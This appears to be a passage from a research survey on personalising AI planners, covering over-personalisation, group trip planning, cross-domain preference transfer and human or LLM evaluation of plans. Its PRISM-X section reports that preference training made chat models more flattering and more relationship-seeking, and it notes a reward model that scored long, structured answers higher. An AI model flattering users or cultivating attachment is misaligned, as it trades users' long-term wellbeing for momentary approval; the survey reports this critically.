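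Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models and report that, for the median model, memories from one area of life distorted answers about another in 53% of test cases. The researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so this figure does not estimate how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

#### Why models apply preferences they know to be unsuitable

Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, found that models can often recognise an unsuitable preference and still apply it. When they asked Gemma 4 31B only whether each preference in BenchPreS applied, it rejected 99% of the unsuitable ones. When they asked it to write the message, a judge scored its use of those preferences 9.44 out of 10.

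The prospect of writing an answer seems to change the decision. Ministral 3 8B rejected 84% of unsuitable preferences when it only had to decide, but 19% when it had to decide and then write. To study this, Jang and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the two labels:

$$s = \log p(\text{apply}) - \log p(\text{suppress})$$

The model applies a preference when $s$ is above zero. Suppose an unsuitable preference scores −3 and a suitable one scores 1, so the model correctly applies only the suitable one. If the instruction to write an answer adds 4 to each, the scores become 1 and 5, and the model applies both. The suitable preference still scores higher, but a cutoff of zero no longer separates the two. Jang and colleagues found this pattern in the models they tested. Subtracting a fixed correction from the score made the models use fewer unsuitable preferences while still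 using most of the suitable ones.

This correction requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. A simpler option is to have the model label each preference before it writes. With Qwen3.5 27B, this lowered the score for using unsuitable preferences from 9.51 to 3.12 and left the use of suitable ones about the same. It helped Ministral 3 8B much less. Since the models decided best when they did not also have to write, a developer could also try making the decision in a separate call and giving the planner only the preferences that pass.

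#### Do people prefer answers that use their memories?

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to questions they had asked in the past. A model wrote the answers with and without memories from these people's lives, and its instructions for using the memories varied.

| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memories | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
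|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

These figures come from questions selected because the memories made a substantial difference, so they may not apply to everyday requests. The figures also varied by model. Under the middle instruction, people preferred the answer with memories 48.1% of the time for Claude Opus 5 and 30.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

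One way to handle conflicting preferences is to write both answers and let a scoring model choose. The researchers trained such a model, which predicted people's clear preferences 72.8% of the time, compared with 58.1% for GPT-5.2 acting as a judge. The number of headings and the length of the answer influenced its score most, so it partly learned to score long, structured text higher. The researchers have not yet tested whether using it to select answers, or to train a model that writes them, makes users happier.

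All these studies of over-personalisation use single answers or messages. A misapplied preference could do more harm in a long plan, where an early choice such as the hotel's location affects every later day.

### Planning for several people

A planner can also misapply a preference by attributing it to the wrong person. In *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), models correctly inferred users' own preferences 42.1% of the time, but only 17.5% of the time when they had to tell other people's preferences from the user's. A planner for a group has to make this distinction constantly.

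*GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests group planning with 650 simulated trips for groups of two to six. The agent joins a group chat, where the travellers usually reveal their preferences only when it asks. Each preference has one of four strengths: must, prefer, avoid or reject. Most groups have conflicts, and the agent can resolve them by asking someone to compromise or by splitting the group for part of the trip.

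A plan gains or loses two points for each strong preference it satisfies or violates, and one point for each weak one. If $u_i$ is the total for traveller $i$, the group's utility and fairness are

$$GU = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_i u_i - \sum_e (K_e - 1)\Big), \qquad GF = 100 \times \frac{\min_i u_i}{\max_i u_i}$$

where $N$ is the number of travellers and $K_e$ is the number of subgroups created by split $e$. The table applies the formulas to three invented plans with no splits.

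| Plan | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Utility | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly museums | 12 | 10 | 5 | 9.0 | 42 |
| A bit of everything | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.0 | 100 |
| A wet campsite | −4 | −2 | −2 | −2.7 | 200 |

Choosing between the first two plans means choosing between total satisfaction and equality. The fairness formula as printed is flawed, because it gives its highest score here to the third plan, which everyone dislikes. The fairness score is therefore meaningful only when every traveller's total is positive.

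Adding up points also lets other people's preferences outweigh a strong objection. If Chloe rejects a restaurant, that counts as minus two points, but Ana and Ben cancel it if they each mildly prefer the restaurant. That may be acceptable if Chloe dislikes the food, but not if she is allergic to it. SimGuide's hard constraints would handle the allergy better. Its ranking would work poorly if applied to the travellers themselves, though, because the person ranked first would decide everything except ties.

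DeepSeek-V4-Pro learned 64% of the travellers' preferences, while none of the other eight models learned more than 31%. It also had the highest fairness score, 54.2. But no model produced a valid plan more than 12% of the time, because most itineraries failed at least one basic check on transport, lodging, scheduling or costs.

Cheng and colleagues calculate utility from the travellers' preferences after any compromises. If the agent persuades Ben to give up a museum he had marked as a must, leaving it out doesn't lower the plan's utility, although Ben may still be disappointed. A developer could also score the plan against the original preferences to see how much each person gave up and whether the same person always compromises.

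## Testing whether a representation can be reused

Someone who has taught a kitchen assistant what they like would rather not have to teach a travel planner or a newer model from scratch. Written preferences transfer fairly well from one language model to another, but less reliably to a new domain. Transfer to a new domain seems to work mainly when the first domain reveals the distinctions that matter in the second. The evidence for this kind of transfer is also weaker than it appears from the published figures, because few tests separate one person's preferences from what people generally like.

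Small changes in setting have little effect on performance. GPT-5.5 lost only a few points of accuracy on placement habits when Xu and colleagues changed the scene, and CLIPR's user study included unfamiliar tasks. Reusing a representation in a new domain is harder because the relevant attributes change. For example, someone who always wants cold drinks may still want to visit a hot beach.

### What a fair test needs

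Suppose a system learns from a person's restaurant choices, then predicts which of two trips they would pick, and is right 70% of the time. To interpret this figure, a reader needs four things:

- **The same person in both domains.** Otherwise the test shows only that similar people make similar choices.
- **A baseline with no profile.** Suppose the system is right 55% of the time when it knows nothing about the person.
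- **Another user's profile.** Suppose a stranger's restaurant profile gives 64%. Much of the improvement then comes from something all the profiles share, such as a reminder to consider price.
- **A same-domain ceiling.** Suppose a profile learned from the person's own earlier trips gives 80%.

If $a_T$ is the accuracy with the transferred profile, $a_S$ the accuracy with the same-domain profile and $b$ the higher of the two baselines, the share of the possible personal gain that transfers is

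$$\frac{a_T - b}{a_S - b} = \frac{70 - 64}{80 - 64} \approx 38\%$$

Without the stranger's profile, $b$ would be 55 and the share would appear to be 60%. The no-profile baseline is still necessary because a stranger's profile can make results worse. With LatentPersonal, another user's vector gave worse results than the average vector, so doing better than a stranger's profile doesn't prove that a profile is useful.

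An early test with people met the first condition. In *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks* (2021), Nemlekar and colleagues learned each person's preferences from a short assembly task, then used them to anticipate what the same person would do when building a model aeroplane. They described preferences with general features, such as the effort an action takes, so the same description could apply to both tasks.

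### From forum discussions to news and back

Liu and colleagues tested whether AlignXplore+'s summaries transfer between AlignX, where users choose between forum replies, and MIND, where they choose between news items. Guessing would be right 50% of the time in both.

| Method | Forum history, news choice | News history, forum choice |
|---|---|---|
| TALLRec, raw history | 49.90% | 49.80% |
| Summary from Qwen3-8B without extra training | 57.90% | 50.40% |
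| AlignXplore+ summary | 74.90% | 51.10% |

The forum summaries were very useful for predicting news choices, but the news summaries were almost useless for predicting forum choices. Each direction had about 1,000 cases, so chance alone could move a result by three points, and the 51.10% result for predicting forum choices is no evidence of transfer.

Liu and colleagues explain the asymmetry by how much each history reveals. Forum choices reveal attitudes as well as topics, while news clicks reveal little beyond topics. The choices being predicted probably matter too. Two news items often differ in topic, so knowing that someone follows politics can be enough to predict which they will choose. Two replies to the same forum post often share a topic. For example, one user preferred a worried comment about election forecasts to a request for drinking game ideas for that evening's debate. Both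 are about the election, so a history of clicking on political news would not help predict this preference.

A representation of a user's preferences learned from one kind of plan could help with some other kinds but not all. Restaurant bookings might show how much someone likes to spend, which would help with choosing a hotel. They would be little help in predicting whether that person prefers to visit museums in the morning.

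However, the histories and the choices came from different people, because no one appears in both datasets. Liu and colleagues converted each user's history to a vector, found the 1,000 most similar pairs across the datasets and swapped the choices within each pair. The 74.90% result therefore shows that a forum user's summary can predict the news choices of another person with a similar history. This could be useful for a new user with no history, but it is not evidence that a person's preferences in one domain predict their own choices in another.

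The figure is also higher than the 71.36% that AlignXplore+ scored on the ordinary MIND test, where it summarised the user's own news history. The two tests used different cases, and the matched pairs may be unusually easy, perhaps because the closest matches are people with one strong interest. AlignXplore+ had also trained on both datasets, so it may have learned to write summaries that help predict anyone's news choices. Giving the reader a randomly chosen person's summary would show how much this matters.

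#### When the history has no rejected options

A system may also have to work with a kind of evidence it wasn't trained on. AlignXplore+ was trained on pairs of chosen and rejected options, but a calendar or a list of bookings shows only what someone chose. When Liu and colleagues removed the rejected options from the histories, accuracy fell from 75.03% to 63.76% on forum replies and from 82.50% to 64.16% on replies that differed in expertise, but rose from 75.80% to 83.60% on films.

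Someone might have enjoyed a film they passed over, so removing it could remove a misleading clue. A rejected reply is more informative because it answers the same post as the chosen one. A rejected plan is probably more like a rejected reply than a passed-over film, since it answers the same request as the chosen plan, so a planner should record the plans a user rejects.

### Shopping histories from the same people

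*MemoryCD* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses years of real people's Amazon product reviews. The cross-domain test covers 323 people who reviewed products in four domains, which are books, electronics, personal care, and home and kitchen. A model reads a person's reviews from one or more of the first three domains and predicts how many stars that person gave each of three recent home and kitchen purchases.

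GPT-5's predictions were off by an average of 0.43 stars without any history and 0.30 stars with the person's electronics reviews. Claude 4 Sonnet's error fell from about 0.9 to 0.55 with electronics reviews. With book reviews, many of the results were close to those with no history. The researchers suggest that people judge electronics and kitchen goods by similar things, such as brand and durability, which seems plausible.

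GPT-5's error was higher with reviews from all three other domains (0.354) than with electronics reviews alone. A-Mem, which organises the combined history into linked notes, lowered the error to 0.316, but ReadAgent, which compresses the history into short summaries, raised it to 0.408. A developer who wants to reuse preferences should therefore test each source separately before combining them.

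For a rough same-domain ceiling, GPT-5's error was 0.261 when it read people's own home and kitchen reviews. On this comparison, electronics reviews provide about three-quarters of the possible improvement:

$$\frac{0.43 - 0.30}{0.43 - 0.261} \approx 0.77$$

The share is only approximate because the ceiling comes from a separate group of 110 people. It may also have little to do with taste in kitchen goods, since a person's electronics reviews also show how generous they are with stars and how people usually rate such products. Predictions based on another reviewer's electronics history would help separate these general rating patterns from information specific to the person.

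The results were worse for ranking products, which is closer to what a planner does. GPT-5 scored 0.299 out of 1 for putting the right products near the top when it read the combined history from other domains. It scored 0.610 for a separate group whose home and kitchen reviews it could read. How generously someone rates things may carry over between domains more easily than which product they would choose.

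### Starting with a few examples from the new domain

A system can also combine old preferences with a little new evidence. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization*, do this in three steps:

1. They train a shared starting adapter on many users and domains. In each training round, the adapter changes to fit a few of one user's exchanges, and the researchers score it on other exchanges from the same user and domain. Training improves the starting point, so that a small change is enough to suit a new case.
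2. For a new domain, a model writes a summary of the user's preferences from other domains. Another component looks at similar domains and produces a set of vectors that represent how people usually write in the new one.
3. The adapter then changes to fit the user's few examples from the new domain, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point.

The penalty is stronger when the evidence is weaker. Its overall strength is

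$$\gamma = \frac{1 + \alpha H}{K}$$

where $K$ is the number of new examples, $H$ measures from 0 to 1 how uncertain the starting model is about the responses in them, and $\alpha$ sets how much that uncertainty counts. If $\alpha = 1$ and $H = 0.2$, the strength is 1.2 with one example and 0.24 with five. One unusual request therefore changes the adapter less than five consistent ones.

On HiCUPID, an evaluator compared each response with the dataset's reference response. Meta-LoRA won 79.4% of these comparisons in the domains it had trained on and between 69.5% (food) and 76.9% (politics) in five new domains. Its win rate fell by about six percentage points on average, roughly half the drop for the best competing methods.

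These results all use five examples from the new domain, so they don't show how well the old preferences work alone. The table separates the effect of the old preferences from that of the new examples, averaged over the five new domains.

| Version | No examples from the new domain | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Written summary of the user's other history | 55.8% | 59.3% |
| Summary and domain vectors | 59.0% | 63.4% |
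| Both, with an ordinary shared adapter | 59.2% | 68.4% |
| Full method | 59.5% | 73.2% |

Without examples from the new domain, the full method scores about 20 points lower than it does in familiar domains, only slightly better than the written summary alone. Most of its advantage therefore comes from learning quickly in the new domain. This is useful in practice, since a single new example raised the win rate from 54.7% to 66.9% in another test. But if the system needs five examples, the user still has to repeat some of the work of teaching it their preferences.

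A win also does not always mean a better answer. When a user asked how to relax after a busy day, the method's answer was a walk through a historic neighbourhood, a history book and bubble tea. Wang and colleagues present this as a success because it combines several of the user's interests. Some people would find it helpful, but others might feel the assistant was showing off what it knew about them.

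### Six weeks of daily life

*Benchmarking Personal Intelligence Agents on Long-Horizon Real-User Daily Traces* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JARVIS-Bench, which covers more of people's lives than any of these tests. For 28 to 44 days, 42 people logged their meals, work, sleep, shopping, travel and leisure. Each person also answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences. A language model reads a person's log and predicts their answers. Each question has four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

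The researchers tested 54 models with increasing amounts of information. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-6 Astra, which performed best when given the whole log, and of the older GPT-5.

| Information about the person | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| First 14 days of the log | 51.2% | 44.7% |
| Whole log | 55.0% | 43.4% |
| Whole log and a profile | 58.9% | 49.4% |
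| Whole log, profile and a summary of the survey answers | 73.2% | 58.5% |

GPT-6 Astra gained 20 points from the whole log, 16 of them from the first two weeks. GPT-5 did slightly worse with the extra weeks. A system may therefore learn most of what it can from a fairly short period, though a preference that appears only at weekends or on holiday would take longer to show.

GPT-6 Astra answered only 73.2% of the questions correctly even in a near-oracle condition, where it received a deliberately vague summary of the person's survey answers. A language model had written the summary after reading those answers. The researchers treat 100% as the ceiling because the answers are the participants' own. But people don't always answer the same question the same way, so a realistic ceiling is probably lower. Repeating the survey a few weeks later would help to establish it.

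Across the 54 models, the whole log raised average accuracy from 34.8% to 47.2%, and the profile added another 3.5 points. The researchers conclude that behaviour contributes much more than the profile. But the profile was added second, so the 3.5 points measure only what it adds to a log that may already contain the same information. The profile might have raised accuracy more if the models had received it first.

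#### Real and synthetic events

About half of the events in the logs are synthetic. People log their lives unevenly, so the researchers had a language model fill the gaps with plausible events. This model used the summary of the person's survey answers and added clues to those answers, such as a late dinner or a change in the order of errands. The researchers then removed the synthetic events and repeated the test on four models.

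| Model | No log | Real events only | Real and synthetic events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 34.7% | 38.1% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 36.0% | 38.6% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.8% | 38.7% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 35.2% | 30.8% | 32.8% |

The researchers conclude that the synthetic events make the evidence denser rather than create it, but this is hard to accept for the whole log. Gemini 3 Pro gained 14.4 points from the full log but only 3.4 from the real events alone, so about three-quarters of its gain depended on the synthetic events, which were written by a model that had been told about the survey answers. Some of the difference may arise because the log of real events is shorter. Even so, the 55.0% result probably overstates how well a model could infer preferences from what people actually record.

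The choice of participants may also make the results look better. Seventy people enrolled and 28 dropped out, eight of them because they did not confirm that their completed log resembled their own life. Excluding these eight is reasonable for data quality, but it leaves the people whom the event-writing model imitated best.

#### Does leisure predict everything else?

JARVIS-Bench includes a test that the researchers call cross-domain transfer. They either remove one domain's events from the log or give the model only that domain's events, then ask all 100 questions. But their main figures cover only the questions about that domain.

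Leisure had the largest effect. For three sizes of GPT-5, removing leisure events lowered accuracy on leisure questions by an average of 12.8 points, and providing only leisure events raised it by 20.8 points compared with no log. The researchers call leisure "the dominant transfer source", but these figures show only that leisure events help models answer leisure questions. To measure transfer from leisure to food, they would need to report accuracy on food questions when models receive only leisure events. They asked those questions, so the answers should exist, but the published breakdown gives only same-domain results.

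The removal test gives indirect evidence of transfer. If a model without leisure events still answers leisure questions better than it would with no log, the improvement must come from the rest of the log. We can roughly estimate this improvement by taking the gain from the whole log and subtracting the average loss when a domain's own events are removed.

| Model | Gain from the whole log | Average loss without the domain's own events | Gain left over |
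|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, average of three sizes | 7.4 points | 5.7 points | 1.7 points |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 13.1 points | 7.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14.6 points | 4.8 points | 9.8 points |

On this estimate, other domains provide about a quarter of GPT-5's gain and two-thirds of Gemma's. The exact shares are unreliable because the calculation gives seven domains equal weight, while the gain from the whole log also includes questions that span several domains. But the difference between them suggests that models differ in how well they use indirect evidence.

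The losses also vary by domain. Removing sleep and waking times lowered the GPT-5 models' scores by only 0.7 points on questions about daily routine, and removing social and exercise events lowered them by 2.5 points on questions about social life and wellbeing. The researchers suggest that the rest of the log contains the same information. If someone often eats dinner at eleven, a model can guess that they go to bed late. Alternatively, the models may have learned little from the removed events.

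The leftover gain may not be personal transfer, for two reasons. First, the model that wrote the synthetic events had access to preferences in every domain, so it could have put a clue about food into a shopping trip. Second, some of the gain may come from learning about the participants as a group. 69% of participants usually went to sleep in the period that the researchers label "deep night", so even a stranger's log could help a model predict someone's bedtime. Another participant's log would be a useful control here too.

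Questions that combine several domains were the hardest. Even with the summary of the survey answers, GPT-6 Astra got only 67.1% of them right. This matters for planning because a weekend away, for example, involves food, travel, spending and leisure.

#### Knowing when to help

JARVIS-Bench also tests whether models can identify when someone would want help and how they feel. On 254 logged moments from 15 people, the best of ten models scored 70.5% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed moments and false alarms. The person wanted help in 111 of these moments, so a program that always offered help would score about 61%. Most of the models' scores with text logs were within six points of that.

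The results for mood were similar. The best model classified 69.9% of events correctly as positive, negative or mixed, but always answering "positive" would have been right 63.4% of the time. A planner that has learned what someone likes may therefore still offer it at the wrong time.

### Using one model's summary with another

Transfer between models is easier to test because the person and the task can stay the same. Liu and colleagues gave AlignXplore+'s summaries to three reader models. The table shows average accuracy over eight tests that required choosing between items or replies.

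| Reader | Raw history | Summary from Qwen3-8B without extra training | AlignXplore+ summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60.5% | 73.6% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.0% | 69.3% | 72.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 72.0% | 71.9% | 76.4% |

The trained summaries beat the untrained ones by three to five points with every reader. Training had evidently taught AlignXplore+ to write information that other models could use, not just phrases that suited one reader. GPT-OSS-20B even did better with AlignXplore+'s summaries than with its own, which gave 72.0%. Some models similarly did better with CLIPR rules from another model.

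Whether a summary helps at all depends more on the model reading it. Qwen2.5 7B did better with the summary than with the raw history on seven of the eight tests. GPT-OSS-20B also did better with the summary on average, but only because of the long-dialogue test. On the other seven tests, it averaged 78.0% with the summary and 79.2% with the raw history.

All three readers are small models that choose between options, so these results don't show whether a planner could follow another model's summary through many steps. A representation also doesn't automatically transfer between models just because it is text, as POPI's long summaries showed.

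### A protocol for testing transfer

A developer can test both kinds of transfer with one group of people. The example here uses meals as the source domain and short trips as the target.

1. **Predict what should carry over.** Before collecting data, list the preferences that should apply in both domains, such as a limited budget or a dislike of crowds, and those that should not, such as a taste for cold drinks. This makes it harder to explain away a bad result.
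2. **Build the source profile first.** Collect each person's meal choices, including the options they reject. Write the profile and fix it before anyone sees a trip, so that nothing from the target domain can leak into it.
3. **Collect choices between correct plans.** Show each person perhaps 40 pairs of trips that all meet the stated request, and record which they pick. Use half of the pairs to build a same-domain profile and keep the other half for testing. Repeat a few test pairs a week later to see how consistent people are.
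4. **Predict the test choices under five conditions.** Give the model no profile, the profiles of five randomly chosen strangers in turn, the person's meal profile, their trip profile, and both of their own profiles together. The last condition shows whether the old preferences still add anything once the system has new evidence.
5. **Compare the conditions person by person.** The meal profile has transferred if it beats both the no-profile baseline and the strangers' profiles. Then calculate the share of the possible gain, using the higher baseline.
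6. **Swap the domains.** Learn from trips and predict meals. AlignXplore+'s results show that success in one direction says little about the other.
7. **Change the model.** Give the same written profiles to a second model, and also have that model write its own from the original evidence. If its own profiles work much better, the first model's wording is probably the problem. For vectors or adapters, this step means retraining, so record the cost as well.
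8. **Have the planner write complete trips.** Ask people to choose between plans made with and without the transferred profile, without telling them which is which. A profile that helps a model to predict choices may still not help it to plan.

The number of people matters more than the number of choices, because one person's choices tend to resemble each other. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between two conditions across $n$ people, the minimum detectable effect at 80% is roughly

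$$2.8 \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If $s$ is 15 percentage points, a test with 50 people can reliably detect a difference of about six points, and a test with 200 people can reliably detect a difference of about three. A pilot with about ten people would give a first estimate of $s$.

A transferred profile can also harm some people even if it helps on average. Someone who eats cheaply at home to save for luxurious holidays would get worse trips from a planner that had learned only about their meals. The developer should count how many people do worse with the transferred profile than with none, and check which preferences misled the planner. If the same few preferences cause most of the errors, the system can use those only in the domain where it learned them and transfer the rest.

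## Checking plans against human judgement

Researchers can ask people to choose between plans, rate a plan or follow one. Suppose an assistant has written two plans for a Saturday in an unfamiliar city. A choice shows which plan the person likes better, but not whether either is any good. A rating from 1 to 5 gives more information about quality, although two people who like a plan equally may rate it differently. Following a plan shows whether the person caught the train and saw what they came to see, but it takes a whole day, and they can't repeat that day with the other plan.

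Most tests use people's choices between plans because these are easy to collect. For a plan that someone has to carry out, this works only if people can tell in advance which plan will serve them better.

### Comparing choices with results

Balepur and colleagues tested this with Planorama, their interface for answering multi-step questions using written plans. They recruited 126 people from university courses and online forums. Four language models wrote two plans for each of 150 maths and 150 trivia questions, 600 plans in all. The plans could guide people but not reveal answers. For a question about where the first tsar was born, the opening step might be to find out who he was. Participants had a calculator for maths, web search for trivia and three minutes per question. They compared plans 5,584 times and tried to use one 4,388 times.

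Nobody could use both plans for the same question, because they would already know the answer the second time. Each plan therefore had its own users, about eight or nine on average, and one group might simply have been better at trivia. To correct for this, the researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of test items together. An item here is a question paired with one of its plans. The probability that person $j$ answers item $i$ correctly is

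$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_i(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}$$

where $\theta_j$ is the person's skill, $\beta_i$ is the item's difficulty and $\gamma_i$ is how sharply success depends on skill. A similar equation for correct answers predicts less time for skilled people and more for difficult items. Since both plans are for the same question, the researchers count the one with the lower difficulty as more helpful.

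Suppose $\gamma = 1$ for both plans. Plan A has a difficulty of 1 and happens to go to people with a skill of 1.5, who succeed 62% of the time. Plan B has a difficulty of 0 and goes to people with a skill of −0.5, who succeed 38% of the time. The raw results favour plan A, but any given person would be more likely to succeed with plan B. The method can correct for this because participants answer many questions, so it can estimate their skill from their other answers.

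When $\gamma$ differs between plans, a plan with a higher difficulty $\beta$ can still give someone a better chance of success. For someone with a skill of 0, a plan with $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 2$ gives a 27% chance of success, while one with $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ gives 38%. This probably doesn't matter much for the main result, since Balepur and colleagues reached the same conclusion using plain averages of accuracy and time.

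### What people's choices predicted

The table shows how often various signals identified the more helpful of two plans. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Signal | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| The plan most people chose | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| The plan GPT-4o chose as a judge | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| The plan that worked better for a GPT-4o agent | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| The plan a reward model scored higher (range of six) | 51.3% to 60.0% | 50.7% to 53.3% |

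No signal reached 63%. With 150 pairs of plans in each column, chance alone could move a result by about eight points, so people's choices may have been no better than guessing.

These figures probably understate how well people judge plans, because the record of which plan was more helpful is also noisy. Suppose 80% of all possible users would succeed with one plan and 60% with the other. If nine people tried each plan, the better one would have the higher success rate only about 82% of the time, counting ties as half. Even a perfect judge would therefore appear to make mistakes, and more of them when the plans were closer in quality.

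A simpler comparison, between people who used the plan they had chosen and people who used the one they had rejected, avoids this problem. The researchers assigned the plans at random, and accuracy and speed were about the same in both groups. A planner that had learned each person's preferences would therefore have done little to improve their accuracy or speed.

People tended to choose shorter plans and, for trivia, plans that repeated words from the question. One question was about the notable works of the film director Andrew Stanton. One plan was to look for his "major films", and the other was to look for his "biggest box office hit". Most people preferred the second plan, but only 67% of those who used it answered correctly, while everyone who used the first did. The second plan's wording led five people to a search result about a single film, which they could hardly have predicted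 from reading the plan.

The researchers also examined 100 failed attempts by people and the agent that used especially unhelpful plans. Most of the failures came from carrying out a correct step badly. A program that checks whether each step is correct would therefore miss much of what makes a plan hard to use.

### When the preference is the goal

Planorama gives no reason to distrust people's choice of drink, because the only goal is to enjoy it, whereas a maths question has a right answer. Balepur and colleagues accept that helpfulness is hard to define for subjective tasks and warn that a system that ignored preferences could become paternalistic.

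Many plans combine factual goals, such as arriving before a museum closes, with matters of taste, such as whether the museum is worth visiting. The Planorama result probably applies to the factual goals, since a person reading an itinerary may not notice that a connection is too short. For matters of taste, a tester can ask people after the trip whether they would choose the same plan again. If their answers usually match their earlier choices, asking beforehand is good enough.

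People may also reward something they would not want in the long run. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries, who had all rated chatbot replies two years earlier, talked to four chat models without knowing which was which. The researchers had trained one model on everyone's ratings and a second that also learned a vector for each person. People preferred these two to the other two, a generic model and one that received a description of the person in its prompt. But the training had also made the models more flattering and more likely to seek a relationship with the user, which people may enjoy during a 52-minute experiment but which may harm them over a year.

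The personal vectors added only a little to what the model had learned from everyone's ratings. Some people's preferences may have changed in two years, which would reduce the benefit of personalisation. A model trained on pooled preferences is a better baseline than a generic one, as the average vector was for LatentPersonal.

### CLIPR with 30 people

Hyk and Saisubramanian tested CLIPR, which turns a conversation into rules, with 30 participants aged 18 to 30. They compared it with GATE, which keeps the conversation itself, and CIPHER, which learns from corrections. Each participant used all three methods in random order. GATE and CLIPR could ask up to five opening questions. The tasks were KitchenAmbig's 14 familiar and 41 unfamiliar decisions. The table compares the results with those from the earlier test with a simulated user.

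| Method | Familiar tasks, people | Familiar tasks, simulated user | Unfamiliar tasks, people | Unfamiliar tasks, simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPR | 84.0% | 94.6% | 87.3% | 97.6% |
| GATE | 69.5% | 100.0% | 85.3% | 96.3% |
| CIPHER | 61.4% | 73.2% or 75.0%, depending on the version | 80.5% | 92.7% |

In tests with people, CLIPR was significantly more accurate than both other methods on familiar tasks. It led GATE by 14.5 points, or about two of the 14 decisions. On unfamiliar tasks, it was significantly more accurate than CIPHER, but its lead over GATE was less than one decision in 41 and was not significant. The study supports using rules for familiar requests, but it doesn't show that rules transfer to unfamiliar ones better than a transcript does.

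It also doesn't show that CLIPR and GATE transfer equally well. If a person's scores with the two methods had a correlation of 0.5, the difference between the scores would have a standard deviation of about 16 points. A test with 30 people could then reliably detect a difference of about eight points at the usual 5% significance level, and detecting a two-point difference would take nearly 500 people. At the stricter 1% level that Hyk and Saisubramanian used, a difference would have to be larger for 30 people to be enough.

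On familiar tasks, GATE had perfect accuracy and came first with the simulated user, but with people its accuracy was 30 points lower and it no longer came first. Part of the drop may come from the shorter conversations with people, since GATE had 15 turns with the simulated user. People may also give vaguer answers than a model that reads from a complete profile. CLIPR could ask for clarification after mistakes, which probably helped it recover from a poor first conversation.

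Participants reported less effort and frustration with CLIPR than with the other methods. The paper's summary limits the claim about effort to a comparison with learning from continual feedback, as in CIPHER. All but one participant agreed that CLIPR's rules represented their preferences accurately. This is encouraging, but rules such as "prefer healthier snacks" would seem accurate to many people. Having participants rate someone else's rules as well would show how much of their agreement is specific to their own.

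The participants were few and young, and the tasks were again single choices from a list. According to the paper, a fixed preference profile applied across all three methods, but it is unclear whether participants followed their own tastes or a profile the researchers had set. If the researchers set it, the study tests how well people can communicate preferences, but not whether they like the resulting decisions.

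### Can a language model judge a plan?

Asking people about every plan is expensive, so developers often use an LLM judge. Whether this is safe depends on what the judge has to decide. Two studies of travel and everyday planning report very different levels of agreement between LLM judges and people, with scores of 0.815 and 0.345 on versions of Cohen's kappa.

Kappa corrects agreement for luck:

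$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each judge gives each answer. Suppose two judges each find 90% of constraints satisfied and agree on 88% of all constraints. They would agree by chance on $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$, so kappa is $0.06 / 0.18 = 0.33$. If each judge found half of the constraints satisfied, the same 88% agreement would give a kappa of 0.76.

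The higher figure comes from Nimasha, Wijerathne and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner*. Three people and GPT-4o rated 100 travel plans from 1 (generic or unsuitable) to 5 (highly tailored to the traveller's profile). The researchers used weighted kappa, which treats a small disagreement as less serious than a large one:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{d_o}{d_e}$$

where $d_o$ is the average gap between two judges' ratings and $d_e$ is the gap expected by chance. The average weighted kappa was 0.815.

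The researchers designed the 100 plans to vary in how personalised they were, which makes high agreement easier to reach. If the ratings were spread evenly from 1 to 5, the average gap expected by chance, $d_e$, would be 1.6, and a kappa of 0.815 would mean an average gap of about 0.3 points. If a developer were instead comparing two good planners, and every plan got a 3 or a 4 in equal numbers, $d_e$ would be only 0.5. The same average gap of 0.3 would then give a kappa of 0.40 because the plans would be harder to tell apart, even though the judge would be just as accurate.

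The human raters also judged plans on behalf of someone else. One profile described a data analyst who paints, visits galleries and enjoys cooking Italian food. The instructions to GPT-4o included an example plan for her, full of galleries and Italian restaurants, with a top rating. She might love it, or she might prefer food on holiday that she doesn't cook at home. The high kappa shows that GPT-4o can match a plan to a profile much as human raters do, but not whether the traveller would like the plan.

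The lower figure comes from SimBench, which Shah used to test plans for users with several life contexts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rescored 560 plans that GPT-4o had scored. The two models' verdicts on single constraints, such as whether a plan avoided late flights, agreed with a kappa of 0.345. The verdicts allowed no partial credit for a near miss, and the plans came from working planners instead of being designed to differ.

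The two judges agreed more closely when their verdicts were aggregated. The correlation between their rankings of individual plans was 0.727, and they ranked the six ways of representing users in the same order. An LLM judge may therefore be reliable enough to compare two methods over many plans, but not to decide whether a single plan breaks one person's rule. The scores also depend on the judge, since GPT-4o's averaged 0.184 higher than the other judge's on a scale from 0 to 1. No people took part in this comparison, so both models could be making the same mistakes.

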